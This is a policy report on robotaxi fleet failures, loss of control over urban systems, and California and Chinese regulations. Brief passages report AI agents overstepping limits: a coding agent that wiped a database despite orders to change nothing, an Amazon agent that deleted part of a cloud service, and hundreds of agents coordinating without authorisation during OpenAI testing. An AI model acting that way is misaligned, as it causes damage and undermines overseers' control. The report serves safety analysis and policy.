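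Five days later, after several days of talks with the city, Waymo paused its service from 4 a.m., ahead of the next storms. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved. The forecast allowed Waymo to pause in advance, but nobody had such warning of the substation fire.

### Earlier and smaller cases

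A failure similar to the one in Wuhan had happened in San Francisco in June 2022, when Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, lost contact with cars in its fleet. The magazine WIRED, citing internal messages, reported that nearly 60 cars lost touch with a company server and stopped working over about 90 minutes. Some of them blocked a street until staff came to move them. Only the small size of Cruise's fleet and the late hour prevented a much larger jam.

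In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. The company said that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars. This explanation is surprising because the festival was several kilometres away, but outsiders had no data to check it. If it is right, phone use by thousands of people disrupted a network that all the cars relied on.

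Two months later, a human driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the collision, so this was a component failure. The Apollo Go cars in Wuhan seem to have stayed where they were when they should have pulled over, but staying in place would have been right for the Cruise car, so no single emergency manoeuvre suits every situation.

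In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars using a parking area in San Francisco began honking at each other, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which is sensible on a street. In the crowded car park, many of the vehicles reversing too close were other Waymos. The neighbours lost sleep until Waymo changed the software. Of the incidents listed here, this was the purest example of an interaction effect, since one car alone would not have honked, and it did the least damage.

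In December 2024, a Waymo car turning at a junction in Los Angeles hit a delivery robot belonging to another company, Serve Robotics, at low speed. Waymo said its car had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. A car that gives a robot less room than it would give a pedestrian can hit a robot that crosses like a pedestrian, even if both machines are working as designed. On that reading, the collision was an interaction effect, but it was a component failure if the car should have avoided any moving object in its way. Serve said a person had been supervising the robot remotely, so the robot may not have been acting autonomously at the time.

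Some dangerous incidents involve only one robotaxi. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked ambulances during a shooting. Gioino lists others that drove into crime scenes in Atlanta and Los Angeles. These are component failures, assuming the cars' specifications require them to keep clear of emergency crews.

### How the incidents sort

| Incident | Type | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
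| Cruise cars lose contact with a server, June 2022 | Common-mode failure | Little |
| Cruise cars stop in North Beach, August 2023 | Common-mode failure | A different cause from the one Cruise gave |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Component failure | Little |
| Waymo cars honk at each other, 2024 | Interaction effect | Little |
| Waymo car hits a delivery robot, December 2024 | Probably an interaction effect | Waymo's specification for avoiding objects |
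| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Interaction effect, made likelier by a shared design | The number of stops that remote staff had nothing to do with |
| Waymo cars obstruct emergency scenes, December 2025 to March 2026 | Component failures | Instructions from officers that a human driver would also have misread |
| Apollo Go cars stop in Wuhan, March 2026 | Common-mode failure | Evidence that the cars overloaded the central system |
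| Waymo cars run out of charge, July 2026 | Probably a common-mode failure | How much charge they had before the jam |
| Waymo cars drive over fireworks, July 2026 | Component failures | Little |
| Waymo cars stall in floods, November 2026 | Small common-mode failure | Evidence that the cars delayed each other's rescue |

Only three of the eleven entries are interaction effects, and one of those is doubtful. Of the three, only the blackout did serious harm, and it is a fairly simple case because all the cars belonged to one company and used the same software. The collision with the delivery robot is the only harmful interaction between different companies' machines. There may be no others because few streets yet have several large fleets, so their absence is weak evidence about what would happen in a city that had them.

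Shared faults have a worse record than interaction effects. They have stopped groups of cars in at least two countries, and the failures in Wuhan and at Cruise were probably similar. A city that worried only about emergent behaviour would miss shared faults. Emergence is also a practical risk, since the blackout delayed an ambulance even though most of the cars appear to have done what their designers intended.

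### Missing data

The table covers only incidents that became public, and companies hold most of the information about the rest. In 2023, San Francisco officials told the state regulator that they didn't know how often robotaxis stopped unexpectedly, because Cruise and Waymo didn't disclose it. Nicholson and colleagues had records of almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, and thought these were probably a fraction of the total. By early August 2023, the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. A public copy of Cruise's answers to a federal agency had the relevant figures blacked out.

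Better disclosure after the blackout was largely voluntary. Waymo at first claimed that its data on stoppages were confidential. It then released the figure of 1,593, but said it still claimed confidentiality for similar data in its quarterly reports. At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how many remote assistants it had for each car on the road, or when it would have more capacity. Without knowing the ratio of assistants to cars, a city can't work out how large a surge would overload the staff next time.

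Some of Waymo's cars presumably stop for two minutes or more on an ordinary Saturday too. The filing doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,593 stops the blackout caused. If the usual number is 100, the blackout multiplied it by about 16, but if the usual number is 800, the blackout only about doubled it.

Crash statistics don't fill this gap. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries, which is relevant to whether the cars are safe to share a road with. But crash statistics don't count a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it, even though the delay may harm a patient several streets away. It is also hard to tell whether such a delay affected anyone's health, and nobody has published evidence on whether the 40-minute delay in San Francisco did.

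Public reports are also biased towards incidents that people film. People film five driverless cars in one junction, but probably not five cars that each delay a bus by two minutes in different neighbourhoods. This makes large clusters look more common, relative to small, scattered effects, than they are. San Francisco is also over-represented because its officials have kept records and held public hearings about robotaxis for years.

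Interactions between different companies' cars would be the hardest to find. If two fleets' cars repeatedly held each other up on a narrow street, each company's log might accurately record only an ordinary wait behind another vehicle, so neither company would have a reason to investigate. Someone would have to compare the two logs by time and position to see that the cars had been waiting for each other.

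## Is loss of control over urban systems a serious concern?

People got traffic moving again after every one of these incidents. Some urban scholars have a larger worry, that cities will gradually hand decisions to machines and be unable to take them back. The evidence so far better supports a narrower worry, that people may lose control of one system for an hour or two when an ambulance needs the road.

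### The argument that cities are giving up control

Cugurullo argues that cities are moving from automation to autonomy. *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with trains and cars. An automated train always follows the same route, but an autonomous car chooses its own. The paper makes a similar distinction between a "smart city" and one that AI helps to run. In a smart city, a dashboard might show officials how much energy buildings are using, and the officials decide how to respond. In a city that AI helps to run, a "city brain" makes decisions about traffic by itself.

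Their argument has roughly three premises:

- Urban AI makes decisions that people used to make, and it may depart from established patterns when it does.
- Governments and companies are giving it more of these decisions.
- Autonomy is a "zero-sum game", so when machines gain autonomy, somebody else loses it.

If all three hold, people's control over the city shrinks. The end point would be an autonomous city, where AI systems do social and managerial work without supervision. Cugurullo and colleagues also expect some of these systems to compete with people and with each other for control of urban spaces and services.

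Much of this is projection. Cugurullo and his co-authors say that the technologies exist in today's cities only "on a limited scale", and they call the emergence of autonomous cities an open question. They see its beginnings in Neom in Saudi Arabia and Beiyang AI Town in China, which are both experimental projects. Cugurullo's earlier article draws on 38 interviews from 2011 and five from 2019 about Masdar City, a planned settlement in Abu Dhabi. Most of these interviews took place years before any company offered driverless rides to the public. Interviews can show what the people behind a project wanted from the technology, but not whether anyone could overrule it once it was running.

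The second premise has the best support. Waymo's paid rides, for example, have grown about tenfold since May 2024.

The first premise fits the incidents less well. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars all followed the same fixed rule, and New York's smart thermostats repeat similar schedules every morning. So far, repetition has caused at least as much of the trouble as improvisation, though Cugurullo and colleagues expect improvisation to replace the repetition of older technology.

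The third premise is true of a single decision, since either the driver or the app chooses the route, but not of control in general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time. In Wuhan, the passengers and apparently the company lost control of the cars, and no machine gained any. Both sides can also gain. A driver who lets an app choose the route gives up some autonomy but may arrive on time more often.

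An article in The Conversation makes the argument more plainly. It explicitly denies that AI is "getting out of control" and blames political decisions that put AI in a position to govern. If that is right, a council can reverse those decisions as long as it has the staff, money and legal power to do the work another way, and the main concern is whether cities will keep that capacity.

### Reasons for doubt

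Sceptics can point out that the disruptions were short and that operators could halt their fleets. Waymo suspended its service within an hour of the surge in requests during the blackout. This is a good reply to fears of machines that cannot be stopped, but halting the fleet would not have helped the fire crews in San Francisco, who needed stationary cars to move.

City traffic also jams without AI. On January 28, 2014, about two inches of snow fell on Atlanta, and schools, offices and government departments sent people home at around the same time. Thousands of drivers spent the night on the motorways. Many abandoned their cars, which then blocked the roads much as stranded robotaxis do. Robotaxis may therefore make an old kind of disaster more frequent, but they haven't introduced a new one. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how much worse the blackout was with robotaxis than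 it would have been with human taxi drivers, and nobody has published one.

Other critics think that talk of autonomous cities goes beyond what exists. Antoine Picon, a historian of cities and technology whom Cugurullo quotes, wrote that "the smart city belongs partly to the imagination". The same may be true of the autonomous city. Saudi Arabia has scaled back its plans for The Line, the linear city meant to be Neom's showpiece.

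Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe, who study how societies govern new technology, object to the word "autonomous". In a 2021 article based on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others, they argued that it hides how much self-driving vehicles depend on the world around them, including roads, digital infrastructure and the behaviour of other people. This dependence should reassure cities somewhat, because people can withdraw many of the things the vehicles depend on. But each of those things can also fail, as remote assistance did in San Francisco.

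The transport engineer Steven Shladover wrote in 2016 that the industry and the press had oversold automated cars. He expected systems limited to particular conditions within a decade, but thought robotic chauffeurs were still decades away. Automated cars now provide half a million paid rides a week, a service that looks a lot like robotic chauffeurs, although the cars stay within defined areas. The argument that the technology is immature is therefore weaker than it was in 2016.

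A better argument for the sceptics is that robotaxis provide only a small share of trips. Roughly a quarter of Waymo's cars were around San Francisco in the autumn of 2026. If those cars also gave a quarter of Waymo's rides, they gave about 18,000 a day. San Francisco's roughly 800,000 residents would make 2.4 million trips a day at three trips each. Robotaxis would then account for less than 1% of trips, and even less if the count included residents of the suburbs that Waymo also serves.

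### What counts as losing control

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and official definitions differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, which requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

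*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's definition of loss of control with the one in the previous edition of the international report. Its example is a coding program that wiped a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing. That would count as loss of control under the code but not under the report, because people easily regained control. Both definitions are about general-purpose AI, so strictly they cover neither robotaxis nor traffic signals. If they did cover driving software, the San Francisco blackout would also count under the code but not under the report.

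Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate the first two using a threshold from American emergency planning, about $1.4 billion of economic losses in today's money.

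The robotaxi incidents are far below that threshold. For the blackout to reach it, each of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported would have had to cost almost $880,000. The scheme's graph makes such events look larger than they are because it uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The threshold scores 62, and an event that cost a hundredth as much would still score 48.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination through rent-setting software adds about $105 million a month to rents. At that rate, the total would pass the $1.4 billion threshold in a little over 13 months. The comparison is loose, since higher rents move money from tenants to landlords, whereas the threshold is for direct losses from a single event. Still, the software may have cost residents far more than any robotaxi jam, even though managers could reject its advice.

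The scheme is poorly suited to slow harm of this kind. It is meant to rate severity and persistence separately, but Stix and colleagues had too little information about persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a short catastrophe from a mild harm that lasts for years. They extracted 40 scenarios from the 130 works they reviewed, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Two of those 12 involve critical infrastructure, and four end in human extinction.

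Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so we need to ask who has lost control and at what level. A delivery company that loses control of one truck can send another, but if an earthquake stops most of its trucks, it loses control of its deliveries too. For a city, a stalled robotaxi is a minor loss of control if ambulances can take the next street, but a serious one if it blocks the only way into a hospital.

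Under this definition, a snowstorm that stops the buses takes some control away from a city. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that losses of control have long occurred. Their definition is useful for working out who lost control over what, but not for judging how much to worry.

### Four questions and three cases

These ideas suggest four questions about any urban system that goes wrong:

1. Could people stop it?
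2. How quickly did service return?
3. Did the harm spread to other systems?
4. Could the city manage without it?

The first two are about persistence and the third is about severity. The fourth is about the difference in levels, since a city can lose control of a system and still get what it needs if it can manage without that system.

| | San Francisco blackout | Wuhan stoppage | American rent software |
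|---|---|---|---|
| Could people stop it? | Yes, but they also needed to move the cars | The cars had already stopped, and some needed a person to come and move them | Managers could reject its advice, but seldom did |
| How quickly did service return? | The next day, where there was power | After about four months, in part of the city | It never stopped, and the federal cases took over three years |
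| Did the harm spread? | Yes, to an ambulance and fire crews | Yes, to vehicles that hit the stopped cars | Possibly, to rents in other buildings |
| Could the city manage without it? | Yes | Yes, and it did | Yes, as most buildings did |

The three cases are fairly reassuring about permanent loss of control, because each city could have done without the system, and Wuhan went without its robotaxis for months. They are more worrying about harm spreading to other services. A fleet that carries under 1% of trips delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, so a system that matters little to a city's transport can still seriously harm its emergency services.

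The second question can mislead, because the time until the streets are clear is a better measure of control than the time until passengers can order a ride. A four-month shutdown may show that the authorities were firmly in control and wanted an explanation first, even though it looks like a severe failure. Waymo, by contrast, returned the next day, before the public had a full account of what had gone wrong.

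The rent case shows the reverse problem. Nothing broke, so no one ever had to act. The managers gained from the system, and each could say no at any time. The tenants who paid for it had no direct way to change the software and had to go to court, which was slow.

None of these cases meets the international report's standard for loss of control. The blackout comes closest to a temporary loss, because for about an hour the company could not direct many of its cars in time to prevent harm. That is serious enough to justify precautions, even though it was neither permanent nor citywide.

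### AI agents and expert opinion

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents coordinated with each other without authorisation while OpenAI was testing them. There is no public record of such agents running a city's traffic signals, power supply or robotaxis. The agents that residents use have some influence over traffic because they can book rides or order deliveries, but they do not control the equipment.

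They could also affect a city through the computing services its systems use. Chin and colleagues describe how an agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They call it a major regional outage, but the service they name, Cost Explorer, is a tool customers use to track their spending, so probably little else stopped working.

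*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes a scenario closer to city life, in which many agents compete for a resource such as energy and exhaust it before people can intervene. It classes this as an accidental loss of control, because no system is trying to escape human authority. The scenario is hypothetical, although car chargers that all start at once already do something similar on a small scale.

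The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the July incident, found early signs of relevant capabilities in current AI, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still says that the evidence concerns particular capabilities and does not prove that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

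These reviews are only partly relevant to cities, because they concentrate on capable general-purpose AI that might act against people's wishes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that an AI could cause loss of control merely by being unpredictable, but leaves that possibility outside its scope. Unpredictability is the more likely cause in urban systems, because a device such as a charging timer has no goals of its own to pursue.

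Surveys have asked about related matters, but apparently not about losing control of city systems:

- In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about the widespread use of driverless cars. 44% thought it would be a bad idea for society, 26% a good idea, and most of the rest weren't sure.
- In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about control over how AI is used in their own lives. 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more.
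- Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In answer to one version of a question about the distant future, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

The first survey predates most people's experience of robotaxis. The other two cover AI in general, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of traffic signals or ambulance routes. Fire chiefs, traffic engineers and the staff who assist the cars would be more useful people to ask.

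### Losing control slowly

A city might also lose control without any incident, by coming to depend on a system so heavily that it can no longer realistically switch it off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly describes weaknesses that build up until a trigger exposes them.

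Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the broadest case for this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI seeks power. In a city, for example, a bus company needs drivers, who can refuse an unsafe route, strike and vote in local elections. Robotaxis can do none of these things, so a company that replaced its drivers with them would gain control over its service, and residents might lose some influence over it.

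Chin and colleagues distinguish between coordinated groups that can lose control, such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole, which has no central authority and can lose control through many small delegations that each made sense. A city is hard to place in either category because it has a council, but residents and companies make most of the choices that create dependence. For example, residents can sell their cars without a council vote.

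Losing control of an autonomous fleet becomes a serious problem when the fleet provides more trips than other transport could take over at short notice. Suppose a fleet provides 1% of a city's trips, and buses, taxis and private cars could absorb another 5%. The council can then suspend the fleet without preventing any trips. But suppose the fleet grows to 15%, and the bus company loses passengers and cuts services, so that spare capacity falls to 3%. Suspending the fleet would then prevent 12% of trips, or 288,000 a day in a city that makes 2.4 million. The council would have the same legal power to suspend the fleet as before, but that power would be much harder to use.

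Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a future in which AI systems have enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a hostile AI or just an ordinary malfunction. Wuhan apparently had such a malfunction but was not in a state of vulnerability, because the city could do without the cars. The same fault would do much more harm in a city that had lost its alternatives to them.

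Operators can also lose their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Suppose ten people in a traffic control centre handle 1,000 incidents a year, or 100 each. If software takes over 99% of these, each person handles one a year, probably a difficult one.

There is some evidence of this effect in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Chin and colleagues cite, studied doctors who had used AI to help find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without AI, they found growths in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed. It would be reasonable to check for the same effect among traffic controllers and the police officers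 who direct traffic when signals fail.

Some organisations notice in time that they have replaced too many staff with AI. The payments company Klarna let an AI assistant handle two thirds of its customer service chats and shrank its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. A city that had let its signal engineers go might take longer to recover, because their replacements would need to learn its junctions.

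Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to notice, because each service can look replaceable on its own. Chin and colleagues report that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through paid connections in 2025. Suppose a city's emergency call centre and traffic centre each lose their software 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both are without software at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If every failure comes from a supplier they share, this rises to more than three and a half days. A city can check its own contracts for shared suppliers, but these may not name the companies its suppliers rely on.

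## Measures that keep urban systems controllable, and their costs

Since the San Francisco blackout, companies and regulators have adopted or proposed many measures to keep autonomous systems under control. Most make one company's product easier to stop, move or supervise. Very few govern how machines from different companies affect each other, although one of the simplest, a random delay in British car chargers, does. Nearly all the measures have drawbacks, and some could cause new jams or shared faults.

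### Stopping without blocking the street

The minimal risk condition comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. Smith has argued for four years that the concept needs a minimum requirement that a stop must meet to count. He also says that a car which pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of SAE's scale. A level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car relies on a person to take over, and a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do that.

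A stricter standard might take years to have any effect in California. The state's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle refers to the April 2021 edition of J3016, according to *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. The state would probably have to update that reference before a new edition applied.

Pulling over also takes space. If 500 robotaxis had needed to park at once during the blackout, on the last Saturday before Christmas, they would have filled more than three kilometres of free kerb at 6.5 metres each. Moving to the side can also be the wrong choice, as it was for the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. A workable minimum standard would therefore have to depend on the circumstances, for example by requiring a car to leave a live lane only when it can confirm that its path is clear.

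In Wuhan, cars apparently stopped where they were because they had lost their connection. China is drafting a related mandatory national standard that would cover this failure, and iFeng reports that the drafters finished the version for approval on June 16, 2026. When communication is unstable or remote help fails, a car would have to carry out a reasonable response by itself and could not leave the problem to remote staff. The requirement would also cover the failure in San Francisco, because a car that waits at a dark junction for an answer has left the problem to remote staff. Testers could check compliance fairly easily by switching off a car's connection on an elevated road, in a tunnel and at a junction, and observing where it ends up.

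The drawback is that cars must make more decisions without remote help. Suppose a car misjudges one in 1,000 junctions where the traffic lights are out, and a remote assistant would catch nine out of ten of those errors. Over 7,000 crossings, roughly the number Waymo reported for the blackout, the cars would make seven errors alone and fewer than one with help. Whether seven errors are worse than a blocked ambulance depends on how many would cause a crash.

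China also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the country had authorised robotaxis again by July 23. A national pause prevents a fault from spreading to more cities while investigators work, but it also holds back companies whose cars were not part of the stoppage.

### Enough help for the worst hour

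A company could hire enough staff to keep its help desk from being overloaded in an emergency, but most of them would not be needed on an ordinary day. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,200 cars sent 120 requests a minute during a blackout and each assistant answered two a minute, so the company would need 60 assistants on duty to keep up. If each car needs help once an hour on an ordinary day, ten are enough. Filling the other 50 posts day and night would take about 210 full-time employees (50 posts × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per employee).

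A company could reduce that cost by training other employees to help in a crisis. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require some kind of backup for remote operations, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Extra staff can't help if the mobile network is down, so a fleet also needs a second way to reach its cars. Smith raised the possibility of using several mobile networks and alternatives to them.

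California came close to requiring at least one remote helper for every three robotaxis. An early version of SB 1246, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese, included that rule, according to a California Legislature analysis. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* quotes Cortese's reasoning that when a car has no driver, the nearest human is the remote operator. The example fleet would need 400 helpers under this rule instead of 60.

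Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a required ratio of helpers to cars has no connection to how often the cars need help. That seems right, since one helper for three cars is wasteful if each car needs help once an hour but too few if each needs it every minute. A better rule would require a result, such as answering nearly all requests within a minute during a simulated blackout, and let the company choose how to achieve it.

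The ratio does not appear in the official digest of the final law, which CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces. The law instead requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. It's unclear how much this will achieve. If the maximum means the number of assistants on duty, a company with 40 assistants and 40 good connections would comply even with hundreds of cars waiting. The law takes effect on July 1, 2028.

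Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring people to answer them. After the blackout, Waymo set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they need confirmation less often.

In the help desk example, marking the region might halve the requests from moving cars. With 40 assistants, the queue would then recover only if fewer than 400 cars were already waiting. The queue would grow by 40 cars a minute during the surge, so the company would have ten minutes to notice it and mark the region, unless the marking also let waiting cars proceed without an answer. In the real blackout, Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to suspend its service, so the alert may matter as much as the marking.

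Both fixes are sensible, but Waymo's filing includes no test results for either. The marking also gives every car in the region the same instruction. If someone draws the region wrongly, the result would be a small common-mode failure in which all of those cars approach working signals with the wrong expectations.

### Waymo's case against a new rule

In January 2026, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The company argued that its cars had recognised dead signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified the necessary improvements. It has incident managers on duty day and night, with more than 100 specialists on call.

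Waymo also opposed a required response time for passenger support. It expects staffing levels and response times to vary as fleets grow and cars can handle more situations without help, so it thinks a fixed standard would hinder innovation. It proposed that each company describe its expected response times in its safety plan.

Speed is the best argument for leaving the repair to the company. Waymo had its alerts working within six weeks of the blackout, whereas SB 1246 takes effect two and a half years after it. A company also knows its own software, and lawmakers could easily write a rule for cars that are obsolete by the time it applies.

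Waymo's argument is much stronger for a repeat of the same blackout than for a different emergency. A fireworks crowd or a flood would not trigger an alert about dead signals, and both stranded Waymo cars later in 2026. Koopman told Reuters that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. A voluntary fix by Waymo also does not bind its competitors, which may have the same weakness without knowing it. A rule requiring every fleet to pass a surge drill would still let each company choose its own fix.

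### A phone line and a no-go area

During the blackout, San Francisco mayor Daniel Lurie tried to direct Waymo's cars by text message, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m., he told Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five messages about stuck cars in three hours. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that her staff had cleared every location before 7 p.m. but had failed to tell him, which left him with no way of knowing for well over an hour whether the problem still existed.

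The main provisions of California's AB 1777, which FindLaw publishes, took effect on July 1, 2026. The law requires a company with driverless cars to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A fire crew can therefore get a specific car moved away from a door, which a power to halt the fleet wouldn't allow. The state can't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

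The second provision is the emergency geofence, a message officials send to a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A city has to prepare for this, because a company has 30 business days to give officials the information they need to send their first message.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A boxed-in car can't leave, however quickly it gets the order. A geofence also moves traffic to its edges. If three companies each route their cars along the nearest open street, they may jam it even though all three have obeyed, and the law doesn't require them to coordinate their detours.

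Advance planning and a geofence did not prevent gridlock at the July 4 fireworks, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Removing some vehicles took three or four hours because the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. It's unclear whether the geofence was an emergency order under AB 1777 or an arrangement for the event, so this is only weak evidence about the law.

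A central override that controlled every company's cars directly would let an official act faster, but it would also attract attackers. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Someone who broke into a citywide override could stop every fleet at once, and so could an ordinary fault in it, even if the companies share no software.

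California avoids part of this danger because officials send a message and each company's staff carry it out. But messages can still be forged. The law allows any "commonly available communication methods", so a company has to be able to tell a real fire chief from someone impersonating one to clear a street.

Human orders can also clash with rules that machines follow among themselves. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend just as the system was telling them to climb. They obeyed the controller, and the other crew descended as the system instructed. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two planes died. An official who takes over one of several self-driving cars in a standoff could create a similar conflict, though at much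 lower speeds.

Remote takeover is too slow for moving traffic. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in the ten seconds a remote helper might need to understand the scene. The powers in AB 1777 are therefore useful mainly for stationary or slow-moving cars, which include most of the robotaxis that have blocked emergency crews.

### Technicians, notices and penalties

Before SB 1246, companies had no legal duty to send anyone to a car that had caused an obstruction, as Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the cities, complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Firefighters and police officers often had to move the car. From July 2028, a company will have to dispatch a local technician immediately when a car is stuck or an emergency official requests one. The state will set reasonable arrival times, replacing an early version's ten-minute limit that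 would have applied regardless of distance or traffic. On July 4, probably no technician could have met that limit by road.

The technicians relieve overloaded human helpers, but street conditions limit them too. If a fleet has 20 technicians and each needs half an hour per car, including travel, the 63 retrievals during the blackout would have taken two hours, and clearing the 100 or so cars in Wuhan two and a half.

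A car that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes can cost its company up to $10,000, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). City and county lawyers can sue for the money. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides average $20 each, the maximum penalty for one car equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue, so a restriction on its permit is a much stronger threat.

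San Francisco wants more than this. In his July letter to the state, Lurie demanded that companies keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt their routes and service in real time during emergencies, share live operational data with the city, and prove through testing that they can handle large events. SB 1246 partly meets the demand for live data by requiring companies to report the location and status of their fleets during a fleetwide failure. It doesn't provide that data on ordinary days, when officials might use it to notice trouble building up. Traffic counters are a poor substitute, because officials would need to know a fleet's size and aims to infer its position from the counts.

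The federal government has so far relied mostly on pressure. In a July letter to developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. A federal bill, H.R. 10033, would set minimum national standards for how the cars must support those crews, but Holland & Knight don't expect this Congress to act on it. Federal law could also weaken California's rules. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that some of the state's vehicle-design requirements, such as the two-way voice device for emergency crews, may encroach on NHTSA's authority.

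### Limits on fleets

A company must complete at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can offer driverless rides commercially in California. Twenty cars averaging 20 miles an hour would finish in a little over ten days of continuous driving. They would be unlikely to meet a citywide blackout in that time, and even if they did, twenty cars would be too few to overload a help desk. The mileage requirement therefore tests how well a car drives, but it provides almost no information about problems that appear only in a large fleet.

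Koopman and Cummings both proposed extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. The right threshold depends on how many cars the company can assist in a crisis. In the help desk example, 40 assistants can keep up with at most 800 cars during a blackout. A regulator could allow 800 cars and raise the limit when the company hires more people or shows that its cars need less help.

The California DMV has had the power to limit a fleet's size since April, and it can also restrict where a fleet drives. On November 11, it used the second power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo had paused freeway trips in May over construction zones, filed a recall in June and later resumed the trips. The same kind of error then recurred. The restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates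 that its corrections work, which is a better test than a company's announcement of a fix.

Cities can also negotiate with companies. In November, San Francisco Mayor Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause its service before a storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). An agreement is quick and needs no legal finding of danger, but it depends on the company's goodwill.

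Limits on where driverless taxis can go are costly for the company that runs them. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman points out that airport trips are a large part of the value Waymo could gain, and that the route to San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets is unpleasant. Any cars that still make the trip add to traffic on those streets, so a limit can move risk to other roads as well as reduce it.

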